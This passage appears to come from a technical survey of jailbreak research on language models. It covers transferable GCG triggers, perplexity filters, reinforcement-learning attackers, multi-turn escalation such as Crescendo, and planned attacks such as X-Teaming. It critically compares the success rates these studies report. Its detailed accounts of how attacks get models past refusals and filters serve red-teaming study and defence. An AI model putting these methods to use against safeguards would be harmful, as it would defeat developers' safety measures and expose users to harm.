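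Wallace and colleagues found triggers whose target answer could be swapped, in models that answer questions by copying a phrase from a paragraph. Each trigger contained the wanted answer, surrounded by words that made the model likely to pick it. The trigger for "why" questions worked 31.6% of the time, and 44.5% of the time when they put a different answer in the same slot without searching for new surrounding words. This is close to asking a model to repeat a sentence, but the surrounding words clearly helped, because the answer alone did much worse.

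Trigger positions within a conversation are the least studied. Wallace and colleagues moved triggers from the start of a paragraph to the end, and the success rate for "why" questions rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) compares triggers placed before and after a request, but only within a single message. Mehrabi and colleagues attacked only at the third turn. None of these experiments shows whether a trigger in an opening message still works after twenty minutes of unrelated conversation. Earlier turns could well matter, since Zou and colleagues report that a prior exchange helped a trigger succeed against Claude 2 in at least one case.

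### Transfer between models

Zou and colleagues attracted most attention with their results on commercial systems. They optimised triggers on two open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, then tested them on models whose weights they couldn't see. The best short trigger got GPT-3.5 to comply with 47% of 388 harmful requests, GPT-4 with 35% and Claude 2 with 2%. They also report 87% for GPT-3.5 and 47% for GPT-4, but those figures count a request as a success if any of four triggers works. The higher figures are a fair measure of risk but overstate universality, since no single trigger achieved them. Zou and colleagues suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies.

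Meade and colleagues repeated the search and tested the triggers on 13 open models. They subtracted the rate of harmful replies each model gave without a trigger, as the second half of the definition of steering requires. The average increase in harmful replies was zero for Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and one version of Starling 7B. Triggers optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa. Two of the three triggers optimised on both Llama models got no harmful replies from either. Developers had trained all the resistant model families on comparisons between better and worse answers, as well as on example answers.

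The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Meade and colleagues reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little to GPT-4. They claim only that GCG doesn't reliably find triggers that transfer consistently, not that no such triggers exist. Some of the remaining difference in results probably comes from how each paper judged success. Meade and colleagues used a classifier trained to detect harmful content, while Zou and colleagues matched phrases in the reply. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches and concludes that judging replies by their opening words substantially overstates success.

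Triggers have mostly transferred poorly to more recent commercial models. Hofer and colleagues tested triggers that had worked on Qwen3-4B on seven other models. The universal triggers succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, compared with 47.5% on the original. The rate was below 2% for GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These attacks were indirect prompt injections against tool-using models, and success required a specific unauthorised action. That is harder to achieve than getting a model to write a given sentence in a chat, so the figures may understate what a user could do.

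Luo and Han (2026) tested ordinary user messages in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. They tried each of 100 harmful requests 15 times with a trigger, dividing the attempts among five GCG triggers from older open models, and 15 times without one. The table shows some of their results alongside the any-of-four figures from 2023.

| Test | Model | Plain requests | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
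| Zou and colleagues | GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| Luo and Han | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| Luo and Han | GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Luo and Han | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

The column for plain requests shows that GPT-3.5 complied with over half of the requests at least once when someone just kept asking. On Claude Sonnet 4, the triggers did no better than repeated plain requests, since a difference of three requests in a hundred could easily be chance. One attack in the same comparison reached 44% on Claude Sonnet 4, but it combined an optimised trigger with a prompt template, and the template may account for most of its success.

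Absolute success rates vary widely between studies, so comparisons within a study are safer. GCG triggers succeeded on 100% of requests with Vicuna-7B in Luo and Han's test, but on 21% in *SALSA* (2026), which mainly presents a trained generator of triggers. In Luo and Han's test, plain requests already succeeded 83% of the time.

The weak transfer to newer systems has at least two possible explanations. Companies may filter known triggers, as Meade and colleagues point out, in which case the models themselves could be as vulnerable as ever. Or safety training may have improved. Open models help separate these explanations because researchers can run gradient attacks on them directly, without a filter. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, such attacks succeeded 62.6% of the time on a Qwen model and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In *AnchorRep*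 (2026), they succeeded 77% of the time on Mistral and 5% on Llama-3-8B. Filters can't explain those differences, so training probably accounts for a good part of the resistance.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer models. Luo and Han left the leading commercial models out of their main experiments because attacks on them almost never worked in pilot runs. This is evidence about triggers borrowed from small open models. It doesn't show that a search with access to a leading model's weights would fail, and outsiders can't run such a search.

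### Perplexity filters

What a perplexity filter stops depends on its limit. Based on the figures from Mehrabi and colleagues, a limit of 1,000 would stop the original triggers and typically those with the fluency term, but would let through a typical message written around a trigger word. A limit of 100 would catch more of those messages but also block more harmless ones. It would probably block more harmless messages than the figure of 39 for unattacked conversations suggests, because a model wrote those conversations.

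Luo and Han found that a perplexity filter reduced the success of five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 by 19.2% on average. Three of the five consist of readable text, which such a filter is unlikely to block. Some attacks of the other two types, which use optimised triggers, must also have got through, because stopping them all would have brought the average reduction to about 40% or more. On three other models, the filter also lowered the scores of answers to normal requests by 8.9%. A small classifier trained to recognise malicious prompts did better on both measures, reducing attack success by 54% and answer quality by only 0.8%.

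Luo and Han's attackers also did not try to adapt to the filter. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) shows that optimised attacks, including GCG, can succeed under a perplexity limit. The filter is therefore most useful against people who paste in a published trigger unchanged, and those triggers mostly fail against recent commercial models anyway.

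## Adversaries trained by reinforcement learning

A *learned adversary* is a model that learns from rewards to write inputs that steer another model. Its messages usually read like something a person might type, so a perplexity filter can't easily flag them. Liu and colleagues built two early ones, in 2019 and 2020, and tested them on a small dialogue model trained on Twitter conversations.

### Working backwards from the reply

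In *Say What I Want*, Liu and colleagues train a Reverse Dialogue Generator, which takes the reply an attacker wants and writes a message meant to produce it. Given the target "i was there", the generator told the dialogue model that it hadn't been invited, and the model replied with exactly those words.

The generator writes one word at a time. If $y^*$ is the target and $S=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$ is the message, its policy is

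$$\pi_\theta(S\mid y^*)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_\theta(w_i\mid y^*,w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the generator's weights. The reward is the cosine between the summed word embeddings of the target and those of the dialogue model's actual reply $D(S)$:

$$R(S)=\cos\big(e(D(S)),\,e(y^*)\big).$$

Liu and colleagues first sent 160,000 tweets to the dialogue model and taught the generator to reconstruct each tweet from the reply it got. They then trained the generator by reinforcement learning with the same replies as targets, counting any similarity below 0.5 as zero. For a new target, the generator writes 50 or 200 candidate messages, and the attacker tries them all and keeps the best.

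### The policy gradient

Training should change $\theta$ so that the average reward goes up. That average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_S \pi_\theta(S\mid y^*)\,R(S).$$

The reward for a given message doesn't depend on $\theta$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$,

$$\nabla J=\sum_S R(S)\,\pi_\theta(S\mid y^*)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S\mid y^*)=\mathbb{E}_{S\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(S)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S\mid y^*)\big].$$

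The right-hand side is an average over messages that the generator writes itself, so the attacker can estimate it from a sample of $N$ messages:

$$\nabla J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(S_j)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(S_j\mid y^*).$$

Query access is enough for this. The attacker owns the generator and can calculate $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and the reward comes from reading the reply.

The formula printed in *Say What I Want* has an extra $\pi_\theta$ inside the average. That factor belongs in a sum over messages, but sampling already picks each message in proportion to its probability, so the printed formula counts the probability twice.

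This could do real damage. Suppose the generator only ever writes two messages, a question about boats that earns 0.5 and a question about seabirds that earns 0.9. It currently picks the seabird question with probability 0.2, and a single number $\theta$ controls that probability through $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. Then $\nabla\log\pi$ is 0.8 for the seabird question and −0.2 for the boat question. The correct gradient is

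$$0.2\cdot0.9\cdot0.8-0.8\cdot0.5\cdot0.2=0.064,$$

which makes the better question more common. With the extra factor it becomes

$$0.2^2\cdot0.9\cdot0.8-0.8^2\cdot0.5\cdot0.2\approx-0.035,$$

which makes the better question rarer, because the boat question's head start outweighs its lower reward. The mistake may exist only on paper, since training did improve the generator. In *Chat as Expected*, the extra factor appears in the middle of the derivation but is gone from the final formula.

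### A fresh attacker for each target

In *Chat as Expected*, Liu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each target after giving up on a single one for all targets. Each generator started as a copy of a model that had learned to write tweets in general, and they stopped training it as soon as one of its messages worked.

They also reward individual words. A score for a finished sentence doesn't reveal which words helped, so for each partial sentence the attacker writes five random completions, sends them all to the dialogue model and averages the scores:

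$$R(w_1,\dots,w_t)\approx\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}R\big(S^{(k)}\big),$$

where every $S^{(k)}$ begins with $w_1,\dots,w_t$. If sentences that start "do you float" average 0.7 and those that start "do you drive" average 0.4, training favours "float" at that point even if one particular sentence about floating went badly. After each round the attacker also imitates its own best sentences, which helps with the slow start.

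When the target is a single word $w^*$, the reward is

$$R(S)=\max_t\Big(p_t(w^*)-\max_{w\neq w^*}p_t(w)\Big),$$

where $p_t(w)$ is the probability that the dialogue model gives to word $w$ at position $t$ of its reply. The reward is positive if the target is the likeliest word somewhere in the reply. In practice Liu and colleagues subtract the average of the current batch and set negative results to zero. Say two messages score −0.37 and −0.05. The average is −0.21, so the second message earns 0.16 and the first earns nothing, although neither got the model to say the word.

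That gradation depends on access to scores, so the results for target words are weak evidence of what a person using a chat window could achieve.

The success rate was 65% on 200 words drawn from the 800 most frequent in the Twitter data, and 30% on 50 malicious words. Liu and colleagues doubled both the number of sentences per round and the number of rounds for the malicious words, so the gap would be larger under equal settings.

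### Queries per target

Under the stated settings, each round takes up to $5NT$ queries, because the attacker writes $N$ sentences of up to $T$ words and completes each partial sentence five times.

| Kind of target | $N$ | $T$ | Queries per round | Round limit | Most queries per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 5 | 5 | 125 | 50 | 6,250 |
| Malicious word | 10 | 5 | 250 | 100 | 25,000 |
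| Similar meaning | 5 | 10 | 250 | 50 | 12,500 |

(This assumes that the settings Liu and colleagues don't mention changing for malicious words stayed the same. Shorter sentences would cost less.)

Successful attacks took an average of 12.64 rounds (about 1,600 queries) for common words and 38.73 rounds (about 9,700 queries) for malicious ones. Failed attacks also use queries. If those averages cover only successful attacks, an attacker needs about 4,900 queries in total for each common word the model is made to say, and about 68,000 for each malicious word.

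By contrast, the 2019 generator needs 160,000 queries before reinforcement learning begins and more during it, but then only 50 or 200 per target. The 2020 system also needs queries in advance when the aim is a reply similar in meaning to the target. Liu and colleagues first sent 200,000 tweets to the dialogue model, so that each attack could start from the five tweets whose replies were closest to the target.

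### How much of it was steering

For targets that were real tweets, both papers use ordinary messages as a baseline. They give the dialogue model the tweet that the target originally answered and measure how close the model's reply is to the target.

| Input | Targets of 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweet | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| 2019 generator before reinforcement learning, one try | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
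| 2019 generator after it, one try | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| 2019 generator after it, best of 50 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| 2019 generator after it, best of 200 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| 2020 system | 0.69 | 0.726 | 0.748 |

For the shortest targets, the 2019 system raised the average similarity from 0.439 to 0.621. Reinforcement learning accounts for 0.040 of that increase, while trying 200 candidates and keeping the best accounts for 0.135. The 0.439 baseline comes from a single try with the original tweet. The best of 200 ordinary tweets would also have scored higher than 0.439, but neither paper reports by how much.

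Many of the reported successes probably required no steering. The passing score was a similarity of 0.5, and the original tweets already average more than that for all but the shortest targets. By this standard, the 2019 system succeeded on roughly 80% to 100% of targets and the 2020 system on 85% to 100%. A passing score of 0.8 is more informative. The 2020 system reached it for over 80% of targets with four or more words if the dialogue model was known to have produced them before, but for only 34.5% of the shorter ones.

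There is no baseline for target words. If a common word appeared in one in a thousand ordinary replies, sending 1,600 random tweets would elicit it at least once about 80% of the time. Someone could still reuse a message found that way to steer the model, but finding it wouldn't have required reinforcement learning.

### From target sentences to target behaviour

Later work mostly targeted a kind of behaviour instead of a specific sentence, and used a classifier to assign the reward. *Automatically Exposing Problems with Neural Dialog Models* (Yu and Sagae, 2021) also placed the attack inside a conversation. Its attacker read the last few messages and wrote the next one, earning a reward if a classifier judged the reply by BlenderBot, an open chatbot, to be unsafe. The attacker worked by adjusting internal numbers in a copy of BlenderBot, so it needed the model's weights.

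Human raters found 9% of BlenderBot's replies unsafe without an attack and 22% with one. Unsafe messages from the attacker also rose, from 16% to 24%, so rudeness may explain part of the increase in unsafe replies, as it may have for Mehrabi and colleagues. When Yu and Sagae penalized the attacker for unsafe messages, its rate fell to 17%, but 26% of BlenderBot's replies were unsafe. With 150 examples, the difference between 22% and 26% could be chance, but the attack didn't depend on the attacker being rude.

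Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, scaled the idea up to a chatbot based on DeepMind's 280-billion-weight Gopher model. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system to find its faults before others do.) Before reinforcement learning, a copy of Gopher wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning, over 40% of its questions did. However, 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because it had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it drew offensive answers.

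The mathematics of the average reward makes this sort of collapse unsurprising. $J$ is a weighted average of the rewards, so it is highest when all the weight sits on the best message. If one message earns 0.90 and another 0.89, the ideal policy never uses the second. Perez and colleagues expected this and added a penalty for moving away from the attacker's starting probabilities $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the quantity to maximise is

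$$\sum_S\pi(S)R(S)-\beta\sum_S\pi(S)\log\frac{\pi(S)}{\pi_0(S)},$$

and the best policy is proportional to $\pi_0(S)\,e^{R(S)/\beta}$. In the example, if both messages start out equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, the attacker should use the better one 52.5% of the time and the other 47.5%.

The 40% figure came from the weakest penalty tested. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid human attackers, and about as good at drawing offensive replies. The same classifier gave the rewards and scored the results, so the attacker may have learned to exploit some of the classifier's mistakes as well as the chatbot's weaknesses.

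Perez and colleagues also used prompting, rather than reinforcement learning, to generate whole conversations of up to eight messages per side. Offensive replies became more common as these conversations went on, and a reply was more likely to be offensive when more of the earlier replies had been.

### One reward for a whole conversation

Training an attacker to hold a conversation makes each action a whole message and each *episode*, or complete attempt, a whole conversation. He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Turns Matter*, use a typical set-up. Given a target behaviour $b$ and the history $H_{t-1}$, the attacker writes

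$$q_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid b,H_{t-1}),$$

the target model replies, and a judge scores the reply between 0 and 1. The episode ends when a reply passes the judge's threshold or the turns run out.

The probability of a conversation is a product of the attacker's probabilities for its messages and the target model's probabilities for its replies. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the target model's part doesn't depend on $\theta$, so it disappears from the gradient:

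$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(q_t\mid b,H_{t-1})\Big].$$

The attacker therefore still needs only query access to the target, however long the conversation is.

The trouble is that $R$ arrives at the end. An opening question about seabirds may be what makes the fifth message work, but it earns nothing at the time. Current systems usually run a group of conversations with the same target behaviour and compare them. The *advantage* of conversation $i$ is

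$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)},$$

and it takes the place of $R$ in the gradient. If two conversations out of eight succeed with a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, the successful ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the failures −0.58. If all eight fail, every conversation equals the average and the attacker learns nothing from the whole group. This happens often early in training and with well-defended targets.

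*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids part of the problem by having the attacker write all its messages before the conversation starts. The target model still answers them one at a time, with its own replies in the history, but the attacker makes only one decision. The attacker therefore has far fewer possibilities to explore, but it can't react if the target refuses or misunderstands.

On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, SEMA succeeded on the first attempt 75.0% of the time on average across two small open models and GPT-4.1-mini, compared with 55.1% for the best competing method. Its attacker had trained against only one of the three models, Llama-3.1-8B. Feng and colleagues also report 80.1% on AdvBench, another such collection, but they used 80% of AdvBench for training, so the HarmBench figure is the better guide.

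It isn't clear how much an attacker gains from reading the replies. Both papers trained an attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, then tested it on HarmBench requests with the same classifier as judge. SEMA, which plans in advance, succeeded 70.6% of the time, while the attacker from He and colleagues, which reads each reply, succeeded 79.7% of the time. SEMA's figure counts success only at the last turn, but the other counts success at any turn, which could by itself explain some of the difference.

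### Which turns deserve the credit

When a five-turn conversation succeeds, all five messages receive the advantage of +1.73, including any that did nothing. Working out which ones mattered is the *credit assignment* problem. Liu and colleagues' 2020 system had the same problem with individual words. It tried five completions after each word, which was practical because its sentences were so short. Doing the same with messages would mean finishing the conversation several times from every turn.

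He et al. use a test that takes less computation. They delete one earlier turn from a finished conversation, keep the attacker's last message unchanged, and have the target model answer it again. In conversations where the attack had succeeded, 47.1% of the deletions made it fail. In those where it had failed, 5.9% of the deletions made it succeed.

The percentages for successful conversations are rough, but they do suggest that turns contribute very unequally. Replies are usually random, so an attack that works four times in five will fail one time in five when the model answers again, even if nothing was deleted. That inflates the share of turns that look critical. The share that look redundant can also be inflated, because two turns can have the same effect. If a user discusses floating pelicans in both the second and third turns, deleting either one leaves the other in place, so both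 look redundant although the attack needs one of them.

The credit for a turn is the drop in the judge's score when that turn is missing. Suppose a conversation scores 0.9, and the score falls to 0.3 without the first turn, stays at 0.9 without the second and falls to 0.6 without the third. The credits are 0.6, 0 and 0.3. He and colleagues convert the credits into weights $m_t$ that average 1 over the conversation, and train each message with

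$$A_t=m_tA+p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is a penalty if the target model refused at that turn. Failed conversations need a different rule, since deleting a turn from them rarely changes anything. For those, the method puts more of the blame on messages that look out of place next to the same stage of successful conversations.

The untrained attacker succeeded 29.0% of the time, averaged over three open models and three sets of requests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with equal credit for every turn, raised this to 72.4%, and turn-by-turn credit and the refusal penalty raised it to 85.0%. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore accounted for most of the improvement. He and colleagues report a relative gain of about 25% over the strongest earlier method, but that figure uses their best attacker, which had trained against two models at once. The like-for-like gain, from 72.4% to 85.0%, is about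 17%.

What an attacker learns also depends on the model it trains against. An attacker trained against GPT-OSS-20B succeeded on 56.0% of HarmBench requests when it faced Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 79.7% for the attacker trained against Llama. He and colleagues found that early refusals were much harder to recover from with GPT-OSS-20B than with Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, so whether a cautious or a blunt opening works better can depend on the model. The attacker trained against both GPT-OSS-20B and Llama transferred better. Within five attempts, it succeeded on 96.7% of requests with GPT-4o and 93.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is still a current model.

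### Drifting away from the target

An attacker with a fixed target sentence can check whether the reply matches it. When the target is a kind of behaviour instead, a long conversation can change subject until the model is answering a question irrelevant to the attacker's goal. Feng and colleagues call this *intent drift*. In their example, a conversation meant to get instructions for breaking into a computer ends with a discussion of the ethics of hacking.

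Drift matters for training because the attacker learns whatever behavior earns reward. When Feng and colleagues rewarded it only for avoiding refusals, it learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target model never refused, but the attack success rate was zero. Their actual reward multiplies a score for how well the final reply answers the original request by a score for how harmful and detailed the reply is, so an irrelevant reply earns nothing. When they removed the relevance score, the success rate fell from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though refusals became rarer.

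The same weakness can mislead anyone who measures attacks. Feng and colleagues tested ActorAttack, an earlier attack with a hand-designed plan, on GPT-OSS-20B. A judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted 91.7% of its HarmBench attempts as successes, while two judges that assessed the content counted 14.1% and 3.2%. Even these two gave different success rates for SEMA on the same model, 39.0% and 15.1%.

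### Repeating what works

The attacker that kept asking about invisibility was no fluke. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how fast an attacker's repertoire shrinks. The attacker wrote single messages, and the model it attacked was training at the same time to refuse them. For each harmful request $b$, let $d_b$ be the average embedding distance between pairs of attacks written for that request. The share of the original variety that survives training is

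$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(\text{trained})}{\sum_b d_b(\text{untrained})}.$$

After 24 updates, this measure of variety was between 0.61 and 0.63 in all three runs, while success against the original version of the target model had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety rose to as much as 1.66 times its starting level before it fell.

In Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the attacker had kept 89% of its variety halfway through training against a defender that was learning, but only 50% against one that stayed fixed. A changing defender apparently forces the attacker to keep looking for new attacks, which suggests that the attacker doesn't lose variety because the defender closes off its options. Attacks that resembled an earlier success succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks that resembled an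 earlier failure, so a reward for success alone pushes the attacker toward whatever worked before. Each condition had only one run, and Tava didn't test a different reward, so this explanation is plausible but not established. If it is right, the loss of variety should be worse for someone attacking a deployed model, which normally doesn't learn from the attack.

SEMA shows the same tendency in conversations. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which shares several researchers with *SEMA*, scored the variety of its own attack and six other multi-turn attacks. SEMA was the least varied, scoring 0.174 on AdvBench. Feng and colleagues had noticed that separate training runs settled on quite different approaches. This is compatible with SEMA's low score, because each run keeps using an approach that works, even though the approach differs between runs.

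Collapse is a bigger problem for testers than for attackers, who need only one approach that works. A company that tests its model with a collapsed attacker may fix the one weakness it finds, see the attack's success rate fall to nearly zero, and conclude that the model is safe.

One remedy is to reward variety as well as success. Song and colleagues do this only for attacks that already work reasonably well, and their attacker scored 0.363 for variety. Part of that gain is to be expected, because the training reward and the score both measure embedding distance. A separate classification of strategies gives more convincing evidence. When they compared equal numbers of successful attacks, their attacker had used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA.

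Success rates didn't drop overall. On HarmBench requests, their attacker succeeded within ten attempts 52.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 24.5% for SEMA, and 35.2% of the time against GPT-5-mini, compared with 23.3%. On AdvBench, though, SEMA did better against GPT-5-mini. Neither attacker had trained against these models, both of which now have successors. These success rates are much higher than those of borrowed triggers on recent commercial models, although ten attempts per request is a generous allowance.

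Rewarding variety can cause problems of its own. When Song and colleagues rewarded variety even in attacks that failed, variety rose further, but first-attempt success against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, reports that attackers can satisfy a variety reward by rewording a handful of strategies. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a variety reward slightly reduced success on familiar kinds of request and improved it on unfamiliar ones. But when the researchers added the reward to the configuration that had worked best without it, training broke down completely, and they couldn't explain why.

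## Escalation over several turns

*Escalation* means moving toward a target over several turns, with each turn depending on the earlier ones. Learned adversaries such as SEMA do this automatically, but a person with a chat window can do it too, often with little effort.

Suppose a shop's assistant bot has instructions to recommend only the shop's own kettles, and a user wants it to recommend a rival's. If the user asks for that outright, the bot goes along with it 2% of the time. The user spends three turns on other things first (all these figures are invented):

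| Turn | What the message contributes | What the reply adds to the history | Chance of success if the user asks next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A need, such as a quiet kitchen | A list of features that matter | 3% |
| 2 | A request to rank the features | A statement that noise matters most | 10% |
| 3 | A question about how kettles compare | The fact that the rival's is quietest | 40% |
| 4 | A request for a conclusion | The recommendation | |

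By the fourth turn the bot has supplied both the ranking and the comparison, so the user's last message can be short and doesn't have to mention the rival. A real customer could have the same conversation, and as with persuasion, it is steering only if the user chose the target output beforehand.

Let $q_N$ be the last message, $H_{N-1}$ the history before it, and $q^*$ the plain request sent in an empty conversation. Escalation has helped if

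$$P(r\in Y^*\mid q_N,H_{N-1})\;>\;P(r\in Y^*\mid q^*).$$

In the example that is 40% against 2%.

### Repeating, retrying and inventing a dialogue

A user who sends the same refused request five times also builds up a history, but it consists of refusals and doesn't bring the user closer to the target output. Starting a new conversation clears that history and lets the user try again with the same chance of success, whereas escalation changes that chance.

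Automated attacks usually mix these approaches. MT-JailBench (Zhang et al.) therefore treats advancing to the next turn, retrying the current one, restarting from an earlier point and stopping as separate decisions. Many attacks also *backtrack*. When the model refuses, they delete both the message and the refusal from the history and try other wording, so a transcript with four turns may have taken a dozen messages to produce.

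An attacker can also write an entire conversation, including the model's half, and paste it into one message. Li and colleagues exclude this from their survey of multi-turn attacks. The model may receive much the same text as in a real conversation, but the attacker has to write the replies. In the kettle example, the user would already have to know which kettle is quietest.

An attacker that writes all its messages in advance, as SEMA does, still escalates, because each of the target model's replies depends on the earlier turns.

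### Toxic replies to harmless messages

Researchers studied escalation in chatbots before most of the work on safety-trained models. In *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected harmless messages that had drawn no toxic reply when sent alone. When they sent random sequences of five such messages to DialoGPT and two sizes of BlenderBot, each sequence in its own conversation, some conversations turned toxic.

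In the printed example, the reply to the fifth message scored 0.67 for toxicity, where anything above 0.5 counted as toxic. The reply to the same message sent alone scored 0.34. This suggests that the earlier messages may have made the reply more toxic, but DialoGPT's word choice was partly random, so sending the message alone a second time could also have produced a different score.

Chen and colleagues also trained a chatbot on conversations that grow steadily more toxic and had it talk to the others. It drew toxic replies at rates of 34% to 67%, depending on the model. Harmless messages drew toxic replies at a much lower rate, 10% to 12%, so many of the toxic replies may again have been responses to toxic messages. Of the harmless messages that drew toxic replies, 82% passed a check that tested each message on its own.

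### The attack as a loop

Li and colleagues describe all multi-turn attacks with one loop. The attacker has a target $b$ and a current strategy $\sigma_t$, and may run several conversations at once, numbered by $k$. Write $\mathcal{H}_t$ for all their histories together and $S_t$ for whatever the attacker carries over from one conversation to another. At each turn the attacker first updates the strategy and then writes a message for each conversation:

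$$\sigma_t\sim\mu(\cdot\mid\sigma_{t-1},\mathcal{H}_{t-1},S_{t-1}),\qquad q_{k,t}\sim\pi(\cdot\mid b,H_{k,t-1},\sigma_t,S_{t-1}).$$

The model answers each message on the basis of that conversation's history alone:

$$r_{k,t}\sim\mathcal{M}(\cdot\mid q_{k,t},H_{k,t-1}).$$

Finally the attacker updates the shared notes, extracts a candidate output from the conversations, and has a judge score it:

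$$S_t=\Phi(S_{t-1},\mathcal{H}_t),\qquad s_t=J\big(\Omega(\mathcal{H}_t),\,b\big).$$

The loop ends when the score reaches the passing mark or the turns run out. In the simplest attacks, there is one conversation, $S_t$ is empty, and $\Omega$ selects the latest reply.

The survey sorts attacks into four classes by which part of the loop contains the plan. It covers 45 methods, and its last search was in August 2026. The counts below come from the survey's labels for each method and add up to 83 because a method can belong to several classes.

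| Class | What the attacker controls | In the kettle example | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating the dialogue | The messages, through $\pi$ | Leads from features to a comparison to a recommendation | 40 |
| Refining the strategy | The plan, through $\mu$ | Drops noise and tries energy use when the bot won't compare noise | 32 |
| Exploring branches | Several related conversations, linked by $S_t$ | Tries three follow-up questions from the same point and continues with the best | 8 |
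| Splitting the goal across sessions | The target, reassembled by $\Omega$ | Gets the ranking in one conversation and the comparison in another | 3 |

The first two classes overlap heavily. Of the 45 methods, 28 are labeled as both, including Crescendo and X-Teaming, which serve below as examples of one class each. The distinction is therefore more useful for describing what an attack relies on than for sorting methods. Crescendo depends mostly on how each message builds on the last reply, while X-Teaming adds an elaborate system for choosing and revising plans.

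### Crescendo

Crescendo begins with a general question related to the target, then refers back to the model's own replies and asks for a little more each time. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), all at Microsoft, introduced it in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They first ran it by hand, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded at nearly every task on every model they tried. They then automated it by having GPT-4 write the messages.

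The automated version had up to ten rounds per conversation, ten tries at rewording after refusals, and ten independent runs for each of 50 harmful requests. It succeeded in 56.2% of runs against GPT-4 and 82.6% against Gemini Pro. At least one of the ten runs succeeded for 98% of the requests against GPT-4 and 100% against Gemini Pro. The best of four competing methods averaged 40.0% against GPT-4 and 42.4% against Gemini Pro.

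The abstract gives Crescendo's advantage on GPT-4 as 29% to 61%, which matches those averages when the difference is divided by Crescendo's own score. The competitors' rates were therefore 29% to 61% lower than Crescendo's, which means Crescendo's rate was between 1.4 and 2.6 times theirs.

Russinovich and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker skips turns. They chose a mild target, getting Llama-2 70B to write a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message raised a general subject, the second narrowed it to the word, and the third asked for the paragraph while referring to the word only indirectly. They estimated the chance of success from the first word of the reply, since "Sure" usually led to compliance and "I" to a refusal.

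| Messages sent | Estimated chance that the last one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Second | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
| First, second, third (now identifying the word) | Below 1% |

The first turn made a very large difference to both later ones. More surprisingly, the slightly more explicit final request in the last row nearly always failed, even though the history was the same as in the row above and already full of the word. These results come from a single sequence on a model from 2023, and the first word of a reply is only a rough measure of what follows. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't carry much weight, but the differences are too large to dismiss.

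### Planning an attack

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that divides the attacker's work among several models. A planner writes a varied set of plans, each with a persona, a setting and a route from a neutral topic to the target. An attacker turns a plan into messages, and a verifier scores every reply from 1 to 5. If the score falls from one turn to the next, an optimiser rewrites the message. If a plan ends with turns remaining, the planner extends it.

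It succeeded on 94.3% of HarmBench requests with GPT-4o and 98.1% with DeepSeek V3. Its 96.2% success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a reputation for resisting single-message attacks, drew the most attention. That test allowed 50 plans per request, ten turns per plan and five rewrites per message, for a maximum of 3,000 messages per request, although successful conversations averaged about four turns. With the same allowance, the attack succeeded less often on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 67.9%.

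The success rate depends heavily on the number of plans. Against a version of Llama-3-8B with extra training on multi-turn attacks, Rahman and colleagues succeeded on 70.7% of requests with ten plans and 97.6% with forty, with no further gain at fifty. Some of X-Teaming's success therefore comes from trying many different conversations rather than from conducting any one of them skillfully.

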